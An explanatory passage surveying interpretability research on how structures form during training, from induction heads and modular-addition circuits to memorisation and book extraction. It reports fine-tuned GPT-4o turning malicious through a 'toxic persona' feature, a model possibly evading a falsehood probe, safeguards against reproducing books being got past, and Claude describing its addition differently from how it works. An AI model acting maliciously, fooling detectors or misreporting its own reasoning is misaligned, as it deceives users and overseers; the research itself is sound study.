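3. Calculate the covariance of the two numbers and reverse its sign.

A negative result means that changes that damage the model overall tend to damage this prediction especially, so the head probably supports the prediction. A positive result suggests that the head works against it. Each token has 16 numbers, one per head. Wang and colleagues used a program called UMAP to turn these numbers into a flat map, on which tokens with similar numbers lie close together.

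At step 900, different kinds of token were mostly mixed together. By step 17,500, tokens that continue a repeated pattern had moved to one side, as the induction circuit formed. Spaces that follow other spaces, a group the researchers had not been looking for, had split off from the main body by step 9,000 and later rejoined it as a "spacing fin", in which a token's position depended on how many spaces came before it. The model seems to have learned to count spaces, though nobody has worked out how.

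Training runs from all four seeds produced a similar overall map and developed in a similar order, but different heads performed tasks such as induction in each run. This suggests that the data and architecture largely determine which functions the heads develop, while chance determines which head performs each one. The result comes from one very small model, and the spacing fin may partly reflect a tokenizer that often treats spaces as separate tokens. UMAP can also distort distances, so the researchers relied only on large-scale patterns they could confirm in the original numbers.

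### Counting effective parameters

The same researchers often use another measure, the local learning coefficient, which estimates how complex a model's current solution is without identifying what that solution does. It depends on how much the parameters can vary before the loss gets noticeably worse.

Compare two models with two parameters each. In the first, the loss is w₁² + w₂², so both parameters matter. The settings with a loss below some small tolerance ε form a disc with area πε. In the second, the loss is w₁² and the value of w₂ makes no difference. If w₂ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the good settings form a strip with area 4√ε. When the tolerance becomes 100 times stricter, the disc shrinks by a factor of 100 but the strip only by a factor of 10. In general, the volume of good settings shrinks roughly in proportion to

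ε^λ

and λ is the local learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. In simple cases like these, 2λ is the number of parameters that matter, which is 2 for the first model and 1 for the second. In a neural network, many parameters can compensate for one another, so the effective number can be far below the actual one and need not be whole. Measuring the volume directly is impossible with millions of parameters, so researchers estimate λ by sampling nearby weights that keep the loss low.

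According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, estimates of λ in small transformers change direction at points that match known stages of development, such as the formation of induction heads. Researchers have also calculated λ for single heads in the two-layer model from the embryology study. Heads with similar roles had curves of similar shape. Heads with high values tended to have memorised many common token sequences, while those with low values tended to follow simple rules such as induction or matching brackets. The researchers didn't have to specify these roles in advance, and the method led them to a circuit that nobody had described before.

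A change in λ shows that the solution has become more or less complex, but not what the model learned. If one structure forms while another of similar complexity disappears, λ could stay the same. Estimating λ for single heads also takes a lot of compute, and so far this has been done only in toy models. Researchers have matched changes in λ to events they already knew about, but nobody has yet used λ to predict a transition.

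### Sudden or gradual?

Several of these studies disagree about whether a structure appeared suddenly, often because they use different measures. In the two-layer model, most of the induction circuit's development comes after about step 8,500 when measured by the in-context learning score. In the same training run, a measure of how well the circuit's two attention heads fit together rises more gradually, from around step 2,000.

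A score that gives credit only for perfect answers can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit number, and its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%. Its chance of getting the whole number right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Some researchers have argued on these grounds that the sudden jumps in ability reported in large models are a mirage. That seems to be true of some cases but not all, since other studies have found sharp changes in continuous measures such as the loss on individual examples.

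A real jump in a continuous measure can occur without any single part of the model changing suddenly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) found that many heads in a controlled setting developed gradually and their contributions largely added up, but the combined effect still changed sharply. One way this can happen is that a token's probability rises unevenly as its score increases. If the right token competes with 999 others that all have a score of 0, its probability is 5% when its own score is 4, 52% at 7 and 96% at 10. Heads that raise the score at a steady rate would therefore produce most of the improvement within a short period.

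A model could also learn a thousand small skills, each abruptly, and still have a smooth average loss because the skills appear at different times. Researchers can detect some of these abrupt changes by tracking the loss on individual tokens or groups of similar examples.

Temporary structures are easier to miss. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes transformers that learn to predict random sequences from each sequence's own statistics. They first treat every token as equally likely, then predict whichever tokens have been most common, and finally switch quickly to predicting what usually follows the current token. In the sequence A B A B A B B, for example, B is the most common token, so the intermediate method predicts B. The final method predicts A, because A has followed B twice and B has followed B only once. A progress measure built from the final method could stay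 near zero throughout the intermediate stage, as if the model had learned nothing. Yet the study found evidence that the intermediate method delays the final one.

More frequent checkpoints would help, but few developers release them. Pythia's 154 checkpoints begin almost at the start of training, while OLMo's begin at 2 billion tokens, by which point some structures may already have formed. Later gaps can also hide how quickly a structure forms. In Xu's study, the share of OLMo's heads acting as attention sinks was 7% at 117 billion tokens and 70% at the next checkpoint, 264 billion. The change looks sudden on a graph of the whole run, but it could have been a steady rise over the 147 billion tokens in between.

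## Why does training produce one structure and not another?

A checkpoint from every step of a training run would let researchers say exactly when the induction heads formed, but not whether the cause was the repetitive text, the number of layers, or the way gradient descent adjusts weights. They also couldn't say what would have formed if one of these had been different. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) raises the same objection to the progress measures for modular addition, which divide training into phases but don't explain why gradient descent goes through them.

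To find out why training produces a particular structure, researchers have to change something about training and compare the results. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that most mechanistic interpretability researchers don't do this, because they describe the computations a model performs without asking why they developed.

### Leftovers

Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote the paper, had made the argument earlier in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. Her title refers to the habit of explaining a finished model as if it had no history. An anatomist who assumed that every bone has a present-day use would wrongly explain the human tailbone, which is a remnant of a tail. Saphra thinks that structures in a neural network can also lose their function during training, or arise as side effects and never have one. Others may depend on something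 that formed earlier, or may have displaced a competing structure.

Saphra's best example comes from image classifiers, many of which contain neurons that respond strongly to only one class of image, such as cats. She explains in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that a network performs better if researchers prevent such neurons from developing, which suggests that they aren't necessary for recognising cats. Biderman and colleagues cite later work that identified the neurons as a remnant of early training.

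Switching off a component of a trained network doesn't always reveal that it is a useless leftover from earlier in training, because other components may have adapted to it. Suppose an early component adds 2 to a score and a later one has learned to subtract 2, so together they have no effect. If a researcher removes only the first, the score is 2 too low and the network makes mistakes, so the useless component looks essential.

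One can establish from the finished model alone that a neuron activates on a certain property, and Saphra doesn't claim that every question about a model requires its history. She also says that watching training can't replace experiments for testing causal claims.

### Suppressing attention to grammar

Saphra and her colleagues ran such an experiment on BERT, a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads attend to words that are grammatically connected. If "nests" is hidden in "the bird builds ugly nests", one head might attend to "builds" and another to "ugly". These heads could be what makes BERT good at grammar, or they could be a leftover from training. There was some reason to doubt that they helped, because across training runs with different random seeds, the models with more of this attention weren't better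 at grammar.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found that the attention pattern appeared abruptly, and that scores on a grammar test rose soon afterwards. They then changed the quantity that training minimises:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically connected words)

A positive λ penalises the pattern and a negative λ rewards it. They trained three models for each setting and compared them after 100,000 steps.

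| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss | Language tasks (GLUE) | Grammar (BLiMP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

BLiMP measures how often a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, so guessing would score 0.5. Penalising the attention pattern throughout training lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.67 and removed the sudden improvement in grammar. A general decline in performance doesn't seem to explain this, since the models in the second row were worse still on the other two measures and their grammar score didn't fall. This is good evidence that the pattern contributes to grammar and isn't a leftover. It isn't the only route to grammar, since 0.67 is well above chance. Having more of the pattern than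 usual didn't help.

More surprisingly, the brief penalty slightly lowered the loss. Chen and colleagues explain this by competition between strategies. A model that can't rely on grammatical neighbours at first learns another strategy sooner, and that strategy remains useful. The advantage was no longer significant in longer runs, so it may be mostly a head start. When they kept the penalty on much longer before lifting it, the sudden rise in grammatical attention never came. The worst time to lift it was around step 6,000, when the alternative strategy was just forming. So a temporary change early in training can determine which structures the model has much later, as we would expect from Saphra's argument.

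### Changing the data

A language model can use what it has stored in its weights or what it has just read in the prompt. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied which properties of the training data lead a model to use the prompt. Ordinary text has too many properties to vary one at a time, so they used images of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence had eight labelled characters, followed by a ninth for the model to label. A character's label was normally the same throughout training, so the model could succeed by memorising about 1,600 labels.

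In some sequences, called bursty, the final character had already appeared three times, so the model could also look back and copy its label. Words in real text are bursty too. A rare surname may appear ten times in one article.

To test for in-context learning, the researchers used characters that the model had never seen, gave them arbitrary labels within the sequence, and asked for the label of one more example. Memorised labels are no use here. The models did better on this test when

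- more of the training sequences were bursty;
- there were more kinds of character, which made each one rarer;
- each character had several possible labels, with one of them used consistently within a sequence;
- examples of the same character varied more in appearance.

The same changes tended to make the models worse at recalling labels from their weights. Models had both abilities when the character frequencies were skewed roughly as word frequencies are, with the second most common character half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Recurrent networks, an older design, didn't learn in context from the same data even with as many parameters as the transformers. So neither the data nor the architecture alone explains in-context learning.

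These tests measured what the models could do without identifying the circuits they used. To see how the circuit forms, Singh and colleagues trained small attention-only transformers on a similar task. Each sequence had two labelled characters and a third to label, and the labels were randomly reassigned for each sequence so that the models couldn't succeed by memorising them. The researchers used a technique they call clamping, which fixes some of the network's activations from the start of training, as if that part of the circuit already worked perfectly, so that they can watch how the rest is learned.

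Parts that would each improve smoothly on their own can produce a long plateau followed by a sudden jump when they have to develop together. Suppose success depends on the product of three parts' strengths, a × b × c, and training minimises ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then increases a at a rate of (1 − abc) × bc. If all three strengths start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01, because improving one part barely helps while the other two are weak. If b and c are instead clamped at 1, the rate is 0.9, which is 90 times as fast.

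Singh and colleagues found three such parts in the induction circuit. One passes on information about the previous token, one finds the match, and one copies the label to the output. When the first was clamped, the sudden improvement came after about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. When everything except copying was clamped, the loss fell smoothly from the start. Clamping also showed why more varied data delayed the circuit. More kinds of character slowed matching but not copying, and more labels slowed copying but not matching.

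Having more kinds of character encouraged in-context learning in Chan's study but delayed it in Singh's. The likely reason is that Chan's models could memorise the labels instead, and more characters made memorising harder. Models couldn't do this in Singh's task, so the extra characters only made matching harder.

Singh and colleagues also trained the network with seven of the eight heads in its second layer switched off. Every head could learn the task alone, though more slowly than the full set. The head that learned fastest alone also became the strongest when all eight trained together. This suggests that the heads compete during training, and that the random starting weights give one of them an advantage.

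### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition looked like a clear case of a design choice determining the algorithm. The previous section described networks that place numbers around a circle and add their angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the clock algorithm and describes an alternative called the pizza.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On a 12-hour clock face, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°, so their midpoint is in the direction 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, or one full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2, the right answer. For 1 + 1, the midpoint is at 30°, exactly opposite, and doubling gives 60° again. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, or equivalently which pair of opposite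 pizza slices it is in.

This fails when the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 8 and 2, although the sums are different. In general, if the circle has frequency k and the numbers go up to p − 1, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

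The extra factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues looked for it in two networks trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, so it added up information from both positions. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

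They then trained many networks with mixtures of ordinary and constant attention. Networks with more ordinary attention learned clocks and those with less learned pizzas, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn a clock. Their explanation is that the clock algorithm has to multiply numbers, which attention can do, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. But this explanation covers only a minority of the networks, since about 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones did.

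The pizza network may also have contained a leftover from earlier in training. Besides its three main circles, it had three others that worked best for exactly the pairs on which the main circles failed. Yet the main three alone got 99.7% of answers right, while the other three alone got 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles formed early to compensate for the main circles' weaknesses, then lost most of their role as training pruned the network. Testing this would require checkpoints from training or a run in which the extra circles can't form.

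A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), disputes that there are two algorithms, reporting that clock and pizza networks both work by elimination. In addition modulo 59, for example, a group of neurons with frequency 15 supports answers spaced roughly 4 (59/15) apart. Other groups support answers with other spacings, and only the right answer has support from every group.

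In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the two original networks. For neurons that shared a frequency, they looked at the totals the neurons compute before applying ReLU. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation, and the points formed the same filled disc, the pizza's shape. A clock would have produced only the rim. They also proved that these totals can't form the clock pattern if each is the sum of a wave that depends on a and a wave that depends on b, and a symmetry condition holds. They argue that trained networks almost always meet these conditions.

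So "Why did ordinary attention produce a clock?" may be the wrong question. The two kinds of network still differ, because the score of the right answer depended strongly on the distance between a and b in the constant-attention network and much less in the ordinary one. Whether that counts as a different algorithm depends on how much detail the description of an algorithm includes. Architecture can also have a less debatable effect. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues gave a network the two numbers side by side instead of adding their vectors first, the disc became a doughnut-shaped surface that needs four dimensions.

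### Tracing a head to its training data

The experiments so far changed a whole dataset or design. Researchers use data attribution to study how a result would change if a single training example were removed or given more weight. Retraining the model without the example would measure the effect of removing it directly, but this is infeasible for billions of examples, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions.

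Take a model with one parameter, w, which training sets to the average of its data. If the data are 1, 2 and 9, then w is 4. The 9 is 5 above the average and has a weight of one third, so the estimated effect of removing it is −5/3, which would leave w at 2.33. Removing it would actually leave w at 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The estimate is poor because it extrapolates linearly from a small change in the example's weight to its complete removal. If there were 1,000 data points with the same average, the estimated change would be −0.005 and the true change −0.005005, so the approximation is much better when each example has little effect on w.

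For a neural network, the usual formula is

influence of z on f = −(∇L(z))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

Here z is a training example and f is whatever the researchers want to explain. ∇L(z) describes how training on the example changes the parameters, and ∇f describes how changing the parameters would affect f. H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, so its inverse accounts for how much the rest of the data limits each change.

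In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) apply this to single attention heads. Their f measures how well a head performs its function, such as induction, and they calculate the influence using only that head's parameters. They studied Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters and scored every training example from the period when the heads formed. In the smallest model, the top tenth of the examples accounted for up to half of the total influence on induction heads. Many were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML files, lines of code, and one meaningless string repeated many times. Examples that mattered for one induction head tended to matter for the others, but not for heads of other kinds.

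Because these scores are only estimates, Chen, Luo and Pan retrained the models to check them. When they made training ignore the most influential examples (at most 10% of the total), induction heads formed later or more weakly. When they repeated those examples, the heads formed sooner. Ignoring or repeating randomly chosen examples had little effect. These results are much stronger evidence than the scores alone, because they show that the method found data that affects the heads.

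The heads nevertheless reached similar strength eventually, with or without the influential examples. Even when training ignored a random 95% of the data, induction still developed to some extent. The selected examples therefore explain the timing better than they explain why the model has induction heads. The heads seem to form because of ordinary text in general, almost all of which contains some repetition. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the overall structure of a small model developed similarly from four different seeds. Saphra is right that training history can affect a model, but some structures seem likely to form under almost any history.

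In-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads in these experiments, and Chen, Luo and Pan consider this causal evidence that the heads produce it. The evidence is suggestive, but repetitive text could also have improved in-context learning in some other way.

The method has several other limits:

- Calculating H exactly would be far too expensive, so the researchers treat each layer separately and approximate its part of H with smaller matrices.
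- Restricting the calculation to one head leaves out indirect effects. A text that helps a previous-token head to form will also help the induction head that depends on it, but the induction head's score doesn't include this.
- The scores cover only a window of training, so they can't credit earlier text that prepared the model.
- For models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the researchers only inspected the highest-scoring texts and did no retraining. Their results for SAE features are also preliminary examples.

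The question of how much a training example mattered is also ambiguous. Biderman and colleagues point out that some methods estimate how much an example would matter on average if one shuffled the data and trained again, while others estimate how much it mattered in the actual run. The answers can differ a lot, because what models see late in training influences them more strongly. A document near the end of the run might score highly on the second measure but not on the first.

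### A persona in GPT-4o

In early 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* cites it as a sign of how hard it is to predict what a model will learn from its data.

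In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the mechanism by using an SAE to compare activations before and after fine-tuning. They found several features that had become more active. The most important was one they named the toxic persona feature, which in ordinary text was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers rarer. The feature's activity also helped predict which models were misaligned.

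This explains a good deal about the fine-tuning. GPT-4o already had a feature that made many kinds of malicious text more likely, and strengthening that feature was one way to make the insecure code more likely too, so the model didn't have to learn malice from the code. If this explanation is right, the damage should be easy to undo, and the researchers found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

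The study doesn't explain why GPT-4o had such a feature. The quotations show that villains' dialogue activates it, but the texts that activate a feature most strongly aren't necessarily the ones that formed it. It might have started as a feature for insults or for crime reports and broadened later, much as Cammarata's "iy" neuron did. The study also doesn't show why a single feature influences both bad code and bad advice. Another pretraining run might have produced a separate feature for each, which would have kept the damage local.

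Researchers could test this by pretraining several models on data with and without fictional villains, fine-tuning them all on insecure code, and comparing the results. They could start by applying data attribution to the feature, which takes less compute. Either method would help developers decide whether to filter their training data. Filtering could work if a limited set of documents is responsible for the feature, but it wouldn't help much if the feature comes from nearly everything people have written about wrongdoing.

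### Where theory predicts the result

In simple enough models, we can calculate what training will produce. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has inputs of 2 and 1 and a correct answer of 5. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit perfectly, so the data alone don't determine the result. But gradient descent changes these weights in proportion to their inputs. If both start at zero, w₁ will always be twice w₂, so training must end at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1.

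Now suppose that the model stores each weight as a square, w = u², and that training starts each u at 0.01 and adjusts it in very small steps. Each weight grows in proportion to its current size, so the faster growth of w₁ compounds, and training ends at about (2.49, 0.02). The data and the learning rule are the same, and the model could still represent (2, 1), but it ends up relying almost entirely on one input. Zhao discusses such effects as implicit regularisation.

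This fully explains why training produces one structure and not another in a model with two weights. For larger networks, theory has had some success in explaining the order in which they learn. Biderman and colleagues describe work showing that networks first learn the average differences between classes and only later more complicated statistics. Similarly, language models' early predictions resemble the overall frequencies of words, then of pairs, then of triples. This explains the general course of learning, but not why particular circuits form.

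General theories can also predict the wrong structure. According to the theory of neural collapse, a classifier with P possible answers should spread them evenly through P − 1 dimensions, which would be 58 dimensions for addition modulo 59. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that networks trained on modular addition instead use two-dimensional circles, which reflect the way the numbers wrap around. The theory doesn't account for this wrapping because it treats the answers as unrelated categories.

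Other results depend on assumptions that real models don't meet. Some of the best-known theorems concern extremely wide networks whose internal features barely change during training. Zhao notes that such a theorem may explain why training succeeds without explaining how networks learn features. The proof about discs and doughnuts has a similar gap, because it assumes that neurons respond in waves and doesn't show that gradient descent produces the waves.

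### Steering without a full explanation

Goodfire hopes to control what a model learns without waiting for a complete theory. When a model trains on an example, the gradient g at a given layer shows how the activation there would have to change to lower the loss. If an SAE feature has direction f and strength c, then

c × (f · g)

averaged over the text, estimates how strongly the example acts on that feature. Goodfire applied this to a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. The example affected features for mathematics and for pirate speech, but also for encouraging language and for sentences beginning with "So". A developer might want the model to learn only the mathematics.

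Goodfire reports that deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails, because the model learns another way to represent pirate speech. Its researchers have had more success with a method for reducing hallucinations. They trained a probe to detect false statements and rewarded the model when the probe found none. The probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the model as it processes the text, so the model in training can't earn the reward by hiding information in its own activations and has to change what it writes. Goodfire says that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe still worked on the trained model.

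This result suggests that training against a detector doesn't always break it, although a model could still learn to write falsehoods that the frozen copy doesn't recognise. The result doesn't explain where hallucinations come from. Goodfire expects most of the early benefits to come after pretraining, when the model's main structures already exist, and says its techniques currently work for relatively simple behaviours and small circuits. These techniques depend on labels for the model's parts, and the meaning of those parts can change as training continues.

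### What would it take in a large model?

The most convincing results in this section come from training a model again with one thing changed. This takes little compute for a two-layer transformer but an enormous amount for a frontier model. There are also far too many combinations of data and design choices to try them all. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that researchers very rarely get to see more than one run of a large model. She regards variation between runs as a useful tool as well as a nuisance. Researchers need many seeds to see whether a structure and a behaviour consistently occur together, and if they do, the two are probably linked.

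Researchers could instead run their experiments on small models and extrapolate. This works well for overall loss, which developers routinely predict from smaller runs. Biderman and colleagues want to do the same for other properties and propose three tests of progress: predicting a property before training ends, correcting it during training, and designing a procedure that reliably produces it.

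Developers may not know how to train a model to have even a simple property. Suppose they want an image generator to show women in each profession as often as official employment statistics record. Biderman and colleagues report that matching the proportions in the training images to the statistics isn't enough, and that no known training method achieves the target. These developers know which property they want and can measure it by counting pictures. With a feature like the toxic persona, they would first have to know that it was going to form.

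## When is a model memorising?

People often say that a model has memorised its answers when they doubt that it has learned anything general. In the grokking experiments, for instance, "memorising" covered any way of fitting the training pairs that didn't use rotation. Researchers also use the word in at least four narrower senses.

| Meaning | Example | How researchers can test for it |
|---|---|---|
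| Reproducing a text | Continuing a page of *1984* word for word | Give the model part of a passage and compare its continuation with the original |
| Storing a fact | Naming a company's chief executive | Ask in new words, with no document to consult |
| Looking up cases | Knowing that 6 + 9 ends in 5 | Swap the component for that case with another and see whether the answer changes to match |
| Applying narrow rules | Favouring answers between 150 and 180 | Switch off one rule and see whether the damage is mostly to the cases it covers |

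A model can reproduce text, recall facts or rely on stored answers without doing the other two. It might continue a chemistry textbook word for word but fail to give a boiling point from it when the question is worded differently from the book. Another model might know the boiling point but be unable to reproduce any sentence from the book. A model that has stored only the sums of single digits can use them to add longer numbers it has never seen together.

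### Reproducing books

The usual test for memorised text gives a model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated the probability of an exact match instead:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability of the correct token, given everything before it. Even if every factor is 90%, p is only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, and checked this threshold on books the models could not have seen. In a novel published after Llama 3.1's training data ended, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations came near the threshold.

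In tests of 14 open models on 200 books, most models had memorised little of most books, but there were large exceptions. The figures below show the share of two novels made up of passages that a model would reproduce at least 1% of the time.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |

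Llama 3.1 70B could produce a nearly perfect copy of *Harry Potter* from only the first few words of the first chapter. Yet it had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from the collection the book came from, so an average is weak evidence of how much a model has memorised of any particular book.

Exact matching also misses some memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had no chance of reproducing exactly but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small changes. A model may have learned such a passage from more than one source. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), models can piece a text together from many partly overlapping versions.

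Commercial models have safeguards against reproducing books, but *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests in August and September 2025 recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. Current models have different training data and safeguards, so these figures are weak evidence about them.

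### Counting memorised bits

A model can produce a text without having memorised it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a model that correctly answers "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" The question and answer may have appeared in its training data, but a model that can multiply doesn't need to have stored them. They therefore compare the model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language:

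memorised bits = log₂(p_model / p_reference)

The p's are the probabilities that the model and the reference give to the text, and the result is set to zero if the reference's probability is higher. If the reference gives someone's ten-digit phone number a probability of one in ten billion and the model gives it 50%, the model has memorised about 32 bits. If both give the right answer to 2¹⁰⁰ a probability of 50%, the model has memorised zero bits. That same answer would count as memorised if the reference couldn't multiply, so the result depends on which reference is used.

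To find out how much a model can store, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models on random sequences, which contain no general pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As they added sequences, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.9 million parameters stored 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences.

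These models had at most 20 million parameters. At the same rate, a model with 8 billion could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much. That model could not have memorised most of its training text, even allowing for compression, but 3.6 gigabytes is enough for about 13,000 books the length of *The Great Gatsby*. So limited capacity is no reason to doubt that a model has memorised a particular book.

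The measured rate varies with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with random labels and a different set-up, and measured about 0.78 bits per parameter. Both figures measure how much the models stored in training, so neither is an upper limit on what the architecture could hold.

Morris and colleagues trained small models on real text from which they had removed duplicates. The models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then memorised less of each passage as they learned more general patterns. With enough training data, the models could complete training passages no more often than unseen ones. This is consistent with the *Harry Potter* result, because a popular book is likely to appear many times, at least in part, in imperfectly deduplicated data.

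Another approach is to ask what the model would have done without the text. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) compares two versions of this test. Suppose a model trained without a sentence reaches a loss of 2.0 on it, which later rises to 2.6 as the model overfits its other training data. At that point, a model trained with the sentence has a loss of 2.2. The counterfactual measure compares 2.2 with 2.6 and classes the sentence as memorised. The stricter contextual measure does not class it as memorised, because it compares 2.2 with 2.0, the lowest loss the model reached by learning the language without seeing the sentence.

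### Removing memorised text from the weights

These measures don't identify which parts of a model hold the memorised text. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate memorised from general computation in the weights of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data.

One method for identifying memorisation uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values in some direction. Suppose that direction A has a curvature of 1 on each of 1,000 texts, while direction B has a curvature of 50 on one memorised text and 0 on the rest. The average curvature is 1 for A but only 0.05 for B, even though the memorised text is far more sensitive to B than any text is to A. A low average therefore suggests that few texts depend on a direction.

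The researchers split the weight matrices in three late MLP layers into simple pieces. They estimated each piece's average curvature by multiplying how strongly typical inputs activate it by how much its output affects the loss. They then kept the highest-curvature pieces, which together made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

| Task | Share of original accuracy that remained |
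|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics involving arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering them from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The 16% is for famous quotations, which the researchers had not used to tune the edit. An earlier method, which needs a list of memorised passages to train on, left 60% of those quotations intact. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, giving the typical token about 17% less probability than before.

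OLMo-2 lost nearly all its ability to recite passages but kept most of its facts, so it could not have been answering the factual questions mainly by recitation. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but barely changed on the largest cities of countries.

The damage to arithmetic could be very specific. In one word problem, the edited model followed the same steps as the original and correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. OLMo-2 may have memorised its sums, or exact calculation may need specialised machinery that the model uses on few texts, which would also have low average curvature. Merullo and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right.

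The results on logic also need some caution. In a published example of an improvement, the edited model wrongly evaluated "False or not True" as true, then reached the right final answer through a second mistake. A benchmark that scores only final answers would count this as successful reasoning.

It may not always be possible to remove memorisation without damaging general computation. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied language models that had memorised noisy training examples and found that the circuits for general computation appeared to be subsets of the circuits for memorisation. Deleting the whole memorisation circuit would therefore also delete the general one. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) goes further and treats memorisation as the basis from which generalisation develops.

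### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

For some sums, researchers have traced which parts a model looks up and which it works out. Lindsey and colleagues did this for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. In their attribution graph, two paths ran in parallel:

1. One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92.
2. The other path found the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5.

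Together they favoured 95. The estimate was 3 too low, but it only needed to be less than 5 away from the true sum, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. The next closest candidate, 85, was 7 away from the estimate.

The last-digit path works like the addition table children learn by heart. It needs at most 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, whereas a table of every sum of two numbers below 100 would need 10,000. So Claude seems to have memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but not the answer to 36 + 59.

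The model also used the entry for 6 and 9 in very different settings. The feature for this entry was active on a table of astronomical measurements, where a period began at minute 6 and was likely to last about 39 minutes. It was also active on a citation of volume 36 of a journal, where the year of publication was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the entry, although memorised, is part of a general method for adding.

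When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The attribution graph for that conversation contained the same features as before. Attribution graphs are incomplete, so this one could have missed a carrying step, but Claude's account also left out the rough estimate that the graph showed. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

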